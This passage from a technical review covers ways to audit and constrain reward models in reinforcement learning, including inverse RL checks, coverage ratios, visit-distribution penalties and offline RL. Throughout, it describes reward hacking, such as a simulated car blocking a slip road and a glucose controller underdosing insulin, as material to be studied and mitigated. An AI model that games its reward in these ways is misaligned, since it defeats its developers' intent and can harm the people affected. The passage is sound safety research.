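Castro and colleagues also show this in a simulated room of 16 by 16 cells. Even rows are clearly better than odd rows, but the optimal policy's moves don't reveal this. They gave Abbeel and Ng's method one feature per cell, so it could have represented the true reward exactly. The policies it produced still didn't reflect the difference between even and odd rows.

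Their own method ranks several demonstrators and looks for weights that separate the ranks as widely as possible. They ranked the optimal policy first, followed by one that moves right along even rows, one that moves right along odd rows, and one that moves left along odd rows. The recovered reward preferred even rows, and its policies performed at least 20% better relative to the optimum. This is a small demonstration from a 2011 manuscript that Castro posted unrevised in 2019, but the reason it worked is general. The worse demonstrators went to places the expert avoided, and their rank showed that those places were bad. Ordinary and deliberately bad behaviour can provide the same information when checking a reward model.

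### Fitting a second reward

One way to check a reward model with IRL is to fit a second reward function to the demonstrations and see where the two disagree at the states the expert visits. Potential shaping can change the rewards at individual states without changing which policy is optimal, so the comparison should use the difference in total score between an expert trajectory and an ordinary one from the same start.

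The second reward is trained to prefer the expert, so if it ranks the expert above the trained policy and the reward model does not, we learn nothing beyond the score gap itself. It is more useful for finding what the disagreement is about, such as whether the expert's answers differ in length or substance, and for predicting scores for good behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

This check is easier when people can read the learned reward. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write candidate reward functions as code and improved them by evolutionary search until they fitted expert trajectories. They tested the method on simulated robots, a gridworld and Android phone tasks. A reviewer can read such a reward line by line and look for a condition that the reward model lacks.

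The simplest second reward measures how close the agent is to the expert. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, scored each state by its distance to the nearest state in an expert's trajectory, and compared this with more complicated rules on 32 benchmarks. On one set of recordings from a hopping robot, a policy trained on this distance reached a normalised score of 87, compared with 95 for one trained on the true reward. When agents learned by trial and error instead of from recordings, they made little or no progress unless the reward also depended on timing. Distance is a flawed check on a reward model because it penalises everything unlike the demonstration, including methods better than the expert's.

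A disagreement may also come from the ambiguity of IRL. Two rewards can both fit the expert yet score the same trajectory very differently, and the fitting method picks one of them for reasons unrelated to the expert. A disagreement is convincing only if every reward that fits the expert differs from the reward model in the same way, which we can test without fitting anything.

### Asking whether the reward model fits the expert

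The other way to use IRL is to ask whether the existing reward model belongs to the feasible set. A plain yes or no is too strict, because a model that puts the expert a hair below the best policy fails just like one that puts the expert at the bottom. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, therefore measure how badly a reward fails:

incompatibility = highest J of any policy under R-hat − J(expert, R-hat)

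In their example, the expert chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0, so its incompatibility is 0.01. Another gives the muffin 0, the cake 1 and the soup 0, so its incompatibility is 1. Neither reward is feasible, but the first is much closer to feasible than the second.

If the trained policy is optimal for R-hat, then the first term is the trained policy's own score, and incompatibility is exactly the score gap. In general,

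score gap = incompatibility − what the trained policy falls short of the best possible score

In the coding example, patching is optimal under the reward model and scores 0.6, while the expert scores 0.5, so the score gap and the incompatibility are both 0.1. If training had stopped at a policy that scored 0.45, the score gap would be −0.05, but the incompatibility would still be 0.1. The score gap is thus a lower bound on the incompatibility.

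The measure depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every score by 100 divides the incompatibility by 100, and a constant reward gets zero, the best possible value. Lazzati and colleagues restrict rewards to between −1 and 1, which doesn't fully solve this. One can instead divide the incompatibility by how much the trained policy outscores deliberately bad behaviour. After developers correct C's score in the three-option example, the options score 5, 6 and 1, and this ratio is (6 − 5) / (6 − 1) = 0.2.

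A reward model with low incompatibility can still be unsafe to optimise. An agent trained on the first muffin reward eats the cake. If the cake is actually worth −1 and the muffin 0.99, regret is 1.99, even though the incompatibility is only 0.01. The demonstrations don't rule out these values, because the expert never ate the cake.

Lazzati and colleagues also define incompatibility for imperfect experts. If the expert's true shortfall lies between L and U, incompatibility is the distance from the original measure to that range. If the true shortfall is at most 0.05, a gap of 0.1 counts as 0.05. If it is at least 0.05, a gap of zero also counts as 0.05, because a reward under which the expert looks perfect must be wrong. Choosing L and U requires some knowledge of the true reward.

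### How much data the check needs

Checking one reward is far easier than working out the whole feasible set, as Lazzati and colleagues show with a one-step world. Suppose it has 1,000 equally likely states and two actions. In every state, the first action has reward θ and the second has reward 0. If the expert always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. Determining the feasible set therefore requires observing the expert in all 1,000 states, but that single exception raises the incompatibility of θ = 1 only from 0 to 0.001.

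Their algorithm estimates the two terms separately. It estimates the expert's average score from the demonstrations, with a precision that doesn't depend on the number of states. By the standard inequality they use, about 740 demonstrations are enough to estimate this score to within 5% of the range of possible totals with 95% confidence. The best possible score is harder to estimate because the algorithm has to explore the environment, and in their bound for small, unstructured environments, the amount of exploration grows with the number of states and actions. The algorithm then compares the estimated incompatibility with a threshold to answer yes or no. If the estimate is accurate to within ε, the answer can be wrong only when the true value is within ε of the threshold.

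In tasks such as surgery or driving, sometimes nobody can explore and only recordings exist. The best possible score then depends on where untried actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even unlimited recordings may not determine a reward's incompatibility. Their proof uses two worlds that differ only in the result of an action nobody took, and the same reward has an incompatibility of 0 in one and 1 in the other. They propose reporting the lowest and highest incompatibility consistent with the recordings.

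In the coding example, if there are recordings of the expert, who tests first, but none of patching, then it is unknown where patching leads. If it leads to a dead end worth 0, the expert's 0.5 is the best available score and the incompatibility is 0. If it leads straight to a state that earns 1 at every step, patching scores 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.96 and the incompatibility is 0.46. Recordings of the trained policy remove this uncertainty by showing that patching keeps earning 0.6.

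A reward model is much easier to reject than to approve. A single policy that demonstrably outscores an expert assumed to be optimal is enough to reject it, but approving it requires knowing that no such policy exists.

### Feasible sets from recordings alone

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) studied the feasible set itself under these conditions. Earlier definitions, including the one behind Zhao and colleagues' formula, required the expert to be optimal in every state. The definition in *Offline Inverse RL* requires this only from the starting point onward, so it no longer matters what the expert would do in states it never reaches.

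The exact feasible set still depends on where other actions lead, so recordings can't determine it. The paper instead defines two sets that recordings can determine, one contained in the feasible set and one containing it. The smaller set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in every world consistent with the data, and the larger contains those that do so in at least one such world.

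With limited data, estimates of these sets could be too large or too small. The paper's algorithm, PIRLO, therefore allows for every world within a margin of error around the estimated one. This shrinks the smaller set and enlarges the larger one, so that with high probability the true feasible set lies between them. The paper proposes using the result as a "reward sanity check", which classifies a candidate reward as feasible, infeasible or undecided. It illustrates the check with rewards that people can interpret, using recordings of highway driving.

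There must also be enough demonstrations to include every state the expert visits. If the expert reaches a state in 1% of runs, it takes about 300 recorded runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Recordings of the expert alone are not enough for a good check. *Offline Inverse RL* proves that if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, any reward that is certainly feasible must give that action at least as much immediate reward as every alternative. The true reward in the coding example fails this condition, because the expert's action, running the tests, earns 0 and patching earns 0.6. Without data on patching, the check could not confirm or rule out even the true reward. The trained policy's own runs and ordinary behaviour can supply the missing data.

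Zhao and colleagues use pessimism differently. Their algorithm lowers each estimated reward where data is scarce, so that it is a lower bound with high probability. By the earlier argument about lower bounds, if the estimate is accurate to within ε for an optimal policy, the best policy under the estimate loses at most ε. But the guarantee is relative to one member of the feasible set. Pessimism protects against having too little data, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity of IRL, because no amount of data can show that this member is the true reward.

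These algorithms are all designed for environments small enough to list every state, except for a version of the 2025 method that handles larger environments with a particular linear structure. Text is easier in one respect, because we already know the next state, which is the text so far plus the new token. But the highest-scoring answer is hard to find because there are so many possible answers. Sampling many answers and keeping the best gives a lower bound on the highest score, which is enough to reject a reward model but not to approve one.

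### Rewards recovered for language models

IRL has recently become a popular way to train language models. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations is already a form of IRL, and recovers a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model. Most other work fits a separate reward and trains the language model to maximize it.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) learned rewards from worked solutions to questions in school mathematics, medicine and general science. To keep the reward from depending only on the expert's style, they counted the model's solutions as good if they reached the same answer as the expert's. They also inserted errors into copies of the expert's solutions and counted these as bad, so the good and bad solutions each included both the expert's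 style and the model's.

Training on the learned reward beat fine-tuning on the same demonstrations in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset, counting the best version of the reward for each. Results varied widely between versions. For Qwen2.5-7B on the school mathematics questions, fine-tuning gave 70.1% correct answers, a reward given only for the end of the solution gave 85.8%, and a reward for every token gave 38.4%. Using the reward to choose among 16 sampled solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. The reward also located the step where the reasoning first went wrong with up to 86.1% accuracy, which is close to what a check of expert trajectories needs.

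Wiliński and colleagues fitted one reward for answers to adults and another for answers to children. Each has only eight inputs, including the answer's length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. Given one of GPT-5.1's demonstrations and an answer from OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, the rewards scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when the same rewards chose the best of 16 gpt-oss-20b answers, a judge preferred the choice to a random alternative only 58% of the time, excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too similar. Even so, a second reward that is very good at recognising the expert may not be much use for ranking other answers.

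They also compared their learned reward with the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Training the small Qwen model on the learned reward raised its win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%, while training it on the plain average lowered the win rate to 73.8%. With a Gemma model, the plain average did better, at 75.9% compared with 61.8% for the learned reward. So when a reward learned from demonstrations disagrees with another reward, it isn't safe to assume that the one from demonstrations is right.

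No published study appears to have used a reward recovered from demonstrations to audit a reward model trained on human preferences. In the closest work, *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) audited a trained policy instead. They trained a language model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing the trained model's outputs with the original model's, treating the trained model's as preferred. Because they knew the true reward, they could check the recovered one against it.

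Their method produces a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They add the comparisons in rounds and track how far the distribution narrows. They also insert irrelevant keywords into prompts to see whether uncertainty about the recovered reward rises, as it should, or falls, which suggests that the reward relies on a shortcut. When they train the original model on the recovered reward, toxicity falls about as much as it does with the true reward.

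A distribution over possible rewards would help with the ambiguity of a second reward. Auditors could fit it to human experts' answers paired with ordinary ones, and take a disagreement with the reward model seriously only if nearly all the plausible rewards share it. However, a narrow distribution doesn't prove that the reward is correct, because the distribution also narrows when the features leave out something important.

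## Matching and penalising visit distributions

Inverse reinforcement learning leaves open which of many rewards the expert was pursuing. For some purposes, we can compare policies by their visits without choosing a reward, because two policies that take the same actions in the same states equally often earn the same amount under every reward.

### Similar visits mean similar rewards

*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) compares policies by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their visit distributions. It is 0 for identical visits and 1 for visits that never overlap. Expected reward is an average over visits, so if every reward lies between 0 and R_max,

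difference in J ≤ total variation × R_max

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves this as Lemma 2, with an extra factor of 1 / (1 − γ) because it sums rewards instead of averaging them. In the thermostat example, the room is cold for 10% of one policy's visits and 27.1% of the other's. The total variation and the difference in J are both 0.171.

The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model. If a policy's visit distribution is within 0.05 of the expert's, its true reward is at most 5% of the reward range below the expert's, even though the true reward function is unknown. Its score from the reward model also differs from the expert's by at most 5% of the model's range, however bad the model is. Conversely, if the two scores differ by 20% of the range, the trained policy and the expert must differ in at least 20% of their visits, but the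 gap doesn't show which of them is better.

Similar actions give a much weaker guarantee. Theorem 1 of *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* bounds the difference in J between two policies by ε / (1 − γ) of J's range, where ε is the average difference in their action probabilities. With γ = 0.99, a 1% difference in action probabilities makes this bound as large as the whole range.

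### A classifier that compares visits

In a large environment, most states appear at most once in any recording, so we can't simply count visits. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, known as GAIL, used a classifier instead. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. Run the learner and record its states and actions.
2. Train a classifier to tell these from the expert's.
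3. Update the learner with a reward for states and actions that look like the expert's to the classifier.
4. Repeat with the new learner.

If the learner's visits become identical to the expert's, the best classifier outputs 50% everywhere, as the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that the total reward the learner can still lose grows with the square root of the remaining divergence between the visits, multiplied by the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ). The horizon factor disappears when the loss is measured on the scale of J.

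A classifier that outputs 50% everywhere contains no information about the reward, so GAIL is a way to copy an expert and not a way to find out what the expert values. But before the visits match, the classifier estimates something useful. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of samples from two sources, and a given state makes up a share e of the first and d of the second. Its expected loss is lowest if its output for that state is e / (e + d), and therefore

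output / (1 − output) = e / d

An output of 80% means the state is four times as common in the first source as in the second. This technique is called density-ratio estimation. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in the diabetes simulator, where they could calculate the exact ratios, and found that the classifier approximated them well.

### Checking the reward model's coverage

The same technique can show where a reward model has little data about good behaviour. We train the classifier to distinguish expert demonstrations from the reward model's training data. A high ratio marks a state that the expert often reaches but that is rare in the training data. The largest ratio is the coverage ratio, which limits how much larger the model's error can be on the states the expert visits than on its training data.

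Suppose a coding expert takes four kinds of steps. The last column is unknown in practice.

| Kind of step | Expert's visits | Training data | Ratio | Classifier output | Undervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | 50% | 69% | 0.72 | 42% | 0 |
| Running tests | 30% | 30% | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Searching old versions for the cause of a bug | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 95% | 4 |
| Writing a short program that reproduces the bug | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 95% | 0 |

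The average undervaluation over the expert's visits is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.55. The check correctly flags the searches, which account for 0.4 of the 0.55. It also flags the short programs, although the reward model scores them correctly because they resemble ordinary code. It misses the error in the test runs, which are common in the data but which all the labellers undervalued. A high ratio is therefore a reason to collect labels, but the ratio can't prove that a score is right or wrong.

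The ratios also limit the total error. Their average over the expert's visits, minus 1, is the chi-squared divergence of the expert's visits from the training data, here 3.66. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz),

undervaluation ≤ average error on the training data + standard deviation of that error × √chi-squared

In the table, this gives 0.17 + 0.355 × 1.91 = 0.85, compared with the actual value of 0.55. Estimating the first two quantities requires careful new labels, but only for ordinary behaviour, which is easy to collect.

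If the classifier trains on 1,000 expert steps and 100,000 ordinary ones, an output of 50% means a ratio of 100, not 1. A large classifier may memorise the demonstrations, so we should compute the ratios on demonstrations it hasn't seen. As a control, we can train it to tell two halves of the reward model's data apart, which should give ratios near 1. For chatbots, both datasets need the same prompts, or the ratios will mostly reflect differences in topic.

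A ratio can also be high for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the format of the expert's log files. One remedy is to give the classifier the reward model's internal representation of each state instead of the raw text. This removes differences that can't affect the score, including any that should affect it.

Very high ratios are unreliable. If a kind of step makes up 0.01% of the training data, a sample of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the classifier can't tell it from a step that never occurs. The exact size of a very high ratio matters little for deciding what to label. The best states to label are those where the ratio is high and the expert also loses score relative to the trained policy.

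### Penalising unusual visits

Laidlaw and colleagues use the same ratios to restrict training. They start from a reference policy, which they call the base policy, and assume that the reward model's scores have a positive correlation r with the true reward over that policy's visits. A reward model that fits ordinary behaviour well meets this condition. If its mean squared error over those visits is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9.

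Theorem 5.1 in the 2025 version of their paper gives a lower bound on how much a new policy π improves on the reference:

true gain / σ ≥ (1 / r) × [ score gain / σ-hat − √( (1 − r²) × chi-squared ) ]

Each gain is J for π minus J for the reference, computed under the true reward for one gain and under the reward model for the other. σ and σ-hat are the standard deviations of the true reward and the reward model over the reference's visits, and chi-squared measures how far π's visits are from the reference's.

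The proof uses the same inequality as the coverage bound. If we rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference's visits, then R-hat − r × R has variance 1 − r² over those visits. Moving to another policy's visits can change the average of this difference by at most its standard deviation, √(1 − r²), times √chi-squared. Rearranging gives the theorem.

Take the three-option example after developers have corrected C's score, so that A, B and C score 5, 6 and 1. If the reference policy picks them 1%, 49% and 50% of the time, the correlation is 0.98, as in the EPIC example, and the theorem gives these bounds:

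| New policy | Chi-squared | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 1.04 | 2.12 | 2.46 |
| Always A | 99 | −3.45 | 6.46 |

The guarantee for B is close to the truth, while the guarantee for A is useless because the reference rarely picks A.

To maximise the bound, training subtracts a penalty from the score:

J(π, R-hat) − λ × √chi-squared, where λ = σ-hat × √(1 − r²)

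Here λ is 0.48, so the penalty is 0.5 for always picking B and 4.8 for always picking A. Suppose an expert check leads the developers to correct A's score to 10, but they leave λ unchanged. The best policy under the penalty still picks A only about one time in six. All the scores are now right, so r is 1 and λ should be zero, but nobody can calculate r without the true reward.

The theorem also assumes that the new policy never does anything that the reference never does. Otherwise chi-squared is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. An ideal policy may well break this assumption, since its best moves could be ones that the reference never makes. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that if every improvement requires a new state or action, the bound can't rise above zero. Staying within the reference's range isn't always enough either. In Lemma A.3, they construct a task for any r between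 0 and 1 where some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. In such a task, maximising the bound protects against doing worse than the reference but doesn't guarantee any improvement.

### The glucose simulator

The diabetes simulator shows why the penalty should apply to visits. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, but the reward model mainly measures the cost of insulin. A policy can therefore raise its score by giving slightly less insulin at each step, which is dangerous for the patient, as described earlier. A penalty on actions is small because each dose is close to the reference policy's, but a penalty on visits is larger because the patient's glucose levels become abnormal.

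Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem A.5 generalises the argument. In their construction, an agent can leave a good state for a bad one from which it never returns, and the reward model ranks the bad state above the good one. If γ = 0.99, the reference policy leaves with a probability of 1% per step and a new policy leaves with a probability of 2%, the KL divergence between their actions in the good state is only 0.004, but the new policy spends a third less discounted time there. For any penalty in a broad family of divergences between actions, they show that in some task of this kind a policy can improve its penalised score while its true reward falls below the reference's.

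### How much of the possible gain the penalty recovers

Laidlaw and colleagues' training method, ORPO, alternates between two steps. It first trains a classifier to tell the current policy's visits from the reference policy's, which gives an estimate of the ratio between their visit frequencies. It then lowers the reward of each visit in proportion to the current policy's frequency relative to the reference's, and updates the policy on the adjusted rewards.

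They tested it in three realistic simulators where the true reward is available for evaluation. In the first, automated cars merge onto a motorway. The true reward depends on commute times, but the reward used in training is average speed. In the second, a government sets lockdown levels in a pandemic, and the training reward leaves out political costs. The third is the glucose simulator. The reference policies imitated a standard model of human driving, a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies, and an insulin controller tuned by the simulator's designers. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, with the best setting of each penalty:

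| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Best penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Best penalty on visits | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |
| Share of possible gain recovered by visit penalty | 84% | 21% | 86% |

The last row treats the policy trained on the true reward as ideal. Without a penalty, the policies do far worse than the reference. In the traffic simulator, for example, an automated car stops on the slip road forever so that the cars on the motorway can drive fast. The visit penalty prevents such failures in all three simulators and achieves most of the possible gain in two of them. In the pandemic simulator, it achieves just over a fifth of the gain. This may be because the better policy creates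 situations that were rare under the governments' strategies, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

These results are also somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's weight using the true reward. The weight mattered a lot. In traffic, halving the best weight lowered the median only to −1.35 but made results very unstable across runs, and halving it again lowered the median to −54.35. Too strong a penalty can also do harm. In the glucose simulator, the largest weight they tried gave −113.3, worse than the reference.

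### When no penalty weight works

The penalty can lead to the intended policy only if, at some penalty weight, that policy scores higher than both the reference and the exploit. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested this condition directly by comparing three policies in each of four gridworlds. The frozen policy, which served as the reference, had learned only from safe initial training. The hacking policy had learned from the flawed reward, and the intended policy from the true reward.

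Suppose the flawed reward is 5 for the frozen policy, 8 for the intended policy and 14 for the hacking policy, and the penalty is λ times a policy's distance from the frozen one. The intended policy's distance is 3 and the hacking policy's is 6. The intended policy scores higher than the frozen one only if 8 − 3λ is more than 5, so λ must be below 1. It scores higher than the hacking policy only if 8 − 3λ is more than 14 − 6λ, so λ must be above 2, and no weight meets both conditions. If the hacking policy's distance were 12, any weight between 0.67 and 1 would work.

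Opryshko and colleagues repeated the comparison for ten random seeds. They made each policy random in one of two ways. A soft-Q policy chooses actions with a higher estimated value more often, and an ε-greedy policy takes the best-looking action except for a 5% chance of a random one. The table shows the percentage of seeds for which any weight worked:

| Policies | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
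|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Q | √chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft-Q | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The test considers only three policies, and training with a penalty could produce a fourth that improves on the reference without reaching the intended policy. In the three-option example, the policy that picks A one time in six is such a policy. The table therefore shows that the penalty often can't select the intended policy, but the penalty may still help.

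Laidlaw and colleagues had much better results in their own tomato-watering gridworld. The reference earned 5.86, their visit penalty raised this to 9.17, and training on the true reward reached 8.54. But their reference was a policy trained on the true reward with a 10% chance of a random action, so it already behaved well most of the time, whereas the reference in Opryshko and colleagues' test had never learned from the full environment. A visit penalty seems to work well when the intended policy is close to the reference, which is when undervaluing unfamiliar states matters least.

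Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a safe reference policy. When the agent receives a reward that its learned reward model did not predict, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with the current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. In all seven test tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The safe initial data may explain much of this result, because freezing the reward model after initial training did as well in five of the seven.

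The method uses the current reward model to score new behaviour. If that model scores an expert's way of working too low, the method may discard the experiences the agent needs to learn it. Opryshko and colleagues suggest human demonstrations as one source of initial data, which could reduce this risk.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also assume a known correlation, r. In their max-min method, they look for the policy with the best worst-case result across all rewards that have a correlation of r with the reward model over the reference's visits.

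There is a formula for the worst case. After rescaling, every such reward is r times the reward model plus an uncorrelated part of size √(1 − r²). The worst uncorrelated part is lowest exactly where the new policy goes more often than the reference. If g is the policy's score gain in standard deviations, its guaranteed true gain in standard deviations is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √( chi-squared − g² )

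Subtracting g² removes the penalty for changes in visits that merely follow the reward model's scores. In the three-option example, this raises the guarantee for always picking B from 2.12 to 2.46, which equals the actual gain. The guarantee for always picking A barely changes, from −3.45 to −3.40. The improved bound helps with familiar behaviour but is still almost useless for rare, excellent behaviour.

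The correlation doesn't restrict the reward at all where the reference policy never goes, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. The method therefore treats unseen expert techniques and unseen disasters the same way.

Liu and colleagues compared true rewards in the same simulators. Their reference policies scored close to Laidlaw and colleagues' except in traffic, where theirs earned −1,004 and the earlier one −2,280:

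| | Reference | ORPO | Max-min | Max-min with known features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | not tested |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | not tested |

Max-min did much better in the worst case, as intended, but on the true reward it beat ORPO in only two of the four environments. The comparison is somewhat unfair to max-min, because ORPO's weights came from a search that used the true reward, while Liu and colleagues chose r by worst-case results. Max-min is also sensitive to r. In traffic, r = 0.3 gave −750, but r = 0.5 gave −1,034, slightly worse than the reference.

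The last column assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This makes unseen states less of a problem. The reference's visits restrict the weights, which are the same in every state, so the worst-case reward can no longer take any value in a new state. This version gave the best result in the pandemic simulator. But its worst-case results got worse when Liu and colleagues evaluated it with features of the true reward that were missing from training.

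Liu and colleagues also found that the classifier underestimated some ratios because the original ORPO code updated it only a few times per round. As a result, 0.038% of the traffic policy's visits were to states and actions that the reference never produced. More classifier training cut this to 0.018%. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the classifier detected no such visits for any policy, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed rare ones. A coverage check may likewise find no high ratios only because the classifier is poor. Developers can test this by removing a known kind of step from the reward model's data and checking whether the classifier flags it in the demonstrations.

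### Using the expert as the reference

All these penalties fall on behaviour that the reference rarely shows, so one way to avoid penalising an expert's methods is to use an imitation of the expert as the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues' Corollary A.1 supports this by showing that if the reference is nearly ideal, a policy with a positive guaranteed gain is at least as close to ideal as the reference is.

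Suppose the reference picks A 80% of the time, B 18% and C 2%, and the reward model again scores them at 5, 6 and 1. The correlation with the true reward falls from 0.98 to 0.07, because the model's mistake about A now affects most of the visits. The theory then prescribes a heavy penalty, under which the best policy picks A about 78% of the time and B the rest. This policy earns 9.1, while training on the same scores with the ordinary reference produces one that earns 6.

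Nearly all of this benefit comes from imitation. The reward model helps only by eliminating C, and the heavy penalty also keeps the agent from always picking A, which would earn 10. The developers would need to know that the correlation was so low. If they used the weight for a correlation of 0.98, the penalty would be too weak to stop the agent from switching to B. They could estimate the correlation from new labels on the expert's behaviour, and the coverage check can show where those labels are most needed.

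## Behaviour-regularised reinforcement learning

To penalise unusual visits, developers have to run the agent and see where it goes, but in medicine or driving they may have only recordings. Offline reinforcement learning works from recordings alone, and most of its practical methods keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the data. These methods therefore use the behaviour policy, whether good or bad, as a substitute for the unknown ideal policy.

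### The objective

The learner estimates Q(s, a), the total score from taking action a in state s and following its own policy afterwards. It repeatedly sets

Q(s, a) = R-hat(s, a) + γ × average Q of the policy's next action

The recording supplies the next state, but the policy may choose an action that nobody took there, in which case the action's Q is a guess. Training tends to select overestimates, as described earlier, and the formula copies them back to earlier states. If every step adds an error of 1 and γ = 0.9, the total error approaches 10. These errors can occur even with a perfect reward model.

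Behaviour regularisation subtracts a penalty for actions that the behaviour policy would rarely take. In the version that Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, set out, the agent maximises the discounted total of

R-hat(s, a) − α × KL(π, b) in state s

Here b is the behaviour policy and α is the strength of the penalty. As with the KL penalty on single answers, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

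b(a | s) × exp( Q(s, a) / α )

where Q also counts future penalties. A large α produces an imitation of the data, and a small α produces a policy that trusts Q. An action that b never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its value.

### Expert, mixed and mediocre data

In the three-option example, suppose the developers have corrected C's score, so that the model scores A, B and C at 5, 6 and 1 while their true rewards are 10, 6 and 1. With α = 1, the formula gives these average true rewards:

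| Data | Shares of A, B and C | Imitating the data | Training with A scored 5 | Training with A scored 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80%, 18%, 2% | 9.1 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| Mixed | 20%, 60%, 20% | 5.8 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| Mediocre | 1%, 49%, 50% | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Mediocre, without A | 0%, 50%, 50% | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Training on the faulty model does worse than plain imitation when the data is from experts, because it shifts the policy from A towards B. It still helps a lot with mediocre data, because the faulty model correctly scores C as bad. Correcting A's score helps most with mixed data, where it adds 3.4 points. The correction adds only 1.5 points with expert data, which already contains so much of A, and nothing when the data contains no A.

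Most real datasets are probably mixed. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) combines random, medium and expert recordings in its tests because real datasets rarely come from a single kind of policy. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes offline methods as constrained to stay close to the behaviour policy. When most runs are poor, this constraint keeps the agent close to the average run, so it makes too little use of the few excellent ones.

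Their remedy is to sample good runs more often during training, which is equivalent to having data from a better behaviour policy. They weight each run in proportion to exp(total reward / temperature), with totals rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose 5 of 100 runs come from an expert and have a total reward of 1, while the rest have 0. At a temperature of 0.2, the expert's share of the training samples rises from 5% to 89%. In tests on 62 datasets, this weighting greatly improved three standard offline methods where good runs were rare, and did about as well as ordinary sampling elsewhere. The theory requires an environment without chance events, since otherwise the weights also favour lucky runs.

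Hong and colleagues used recorded true rewards. If the totals instead come from a reward model that scores the expert too low, the same weighting does harm. For example, if the model gives the expert's runs 0 and the others 1, the expert's share falls from 5% to about 0.04%. Developers who know which runs came from experts can instead weight runs by who produced them, or check the reward model on the expert runs first.

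The kind of mixture matters too. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation* (2022) argues that the effect of a mixture depends on how far expert and non-expert runs overlap in the states they visit, not on how bad the non-experts are. It reports catastrophic failures even when the non-expert runs came from an imitation of the expert. A policy that can represent only one typical action per state can also fail by averaging different behaviours. If half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action is to steer straight into it. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found a similar problem in datasets that mixed several objectives, where the learned policy's average action was far from the behaviour it was supposed to copy.

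### Good policies from wrong rewards

Offline training can succeed with a reward unrelated to the task. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in recordings of a hopping robot with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. Policies trained on these rewards often did much better than the behaviour policy, and some did better than policies trained on the true reward. They found similar results with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

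A pessimistic learner avoids anything that might later take it outside the data. Recordings of the hopper stop when it falls, so the learner stays within the data by keeping it hopping. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent trained on any reward in a given class does well under the true reward, provided that every policy that stays within the data and is nearly optimal for a reward in that class is also good under the true one. Data from an ideal policy meets this condition for every possible reward.

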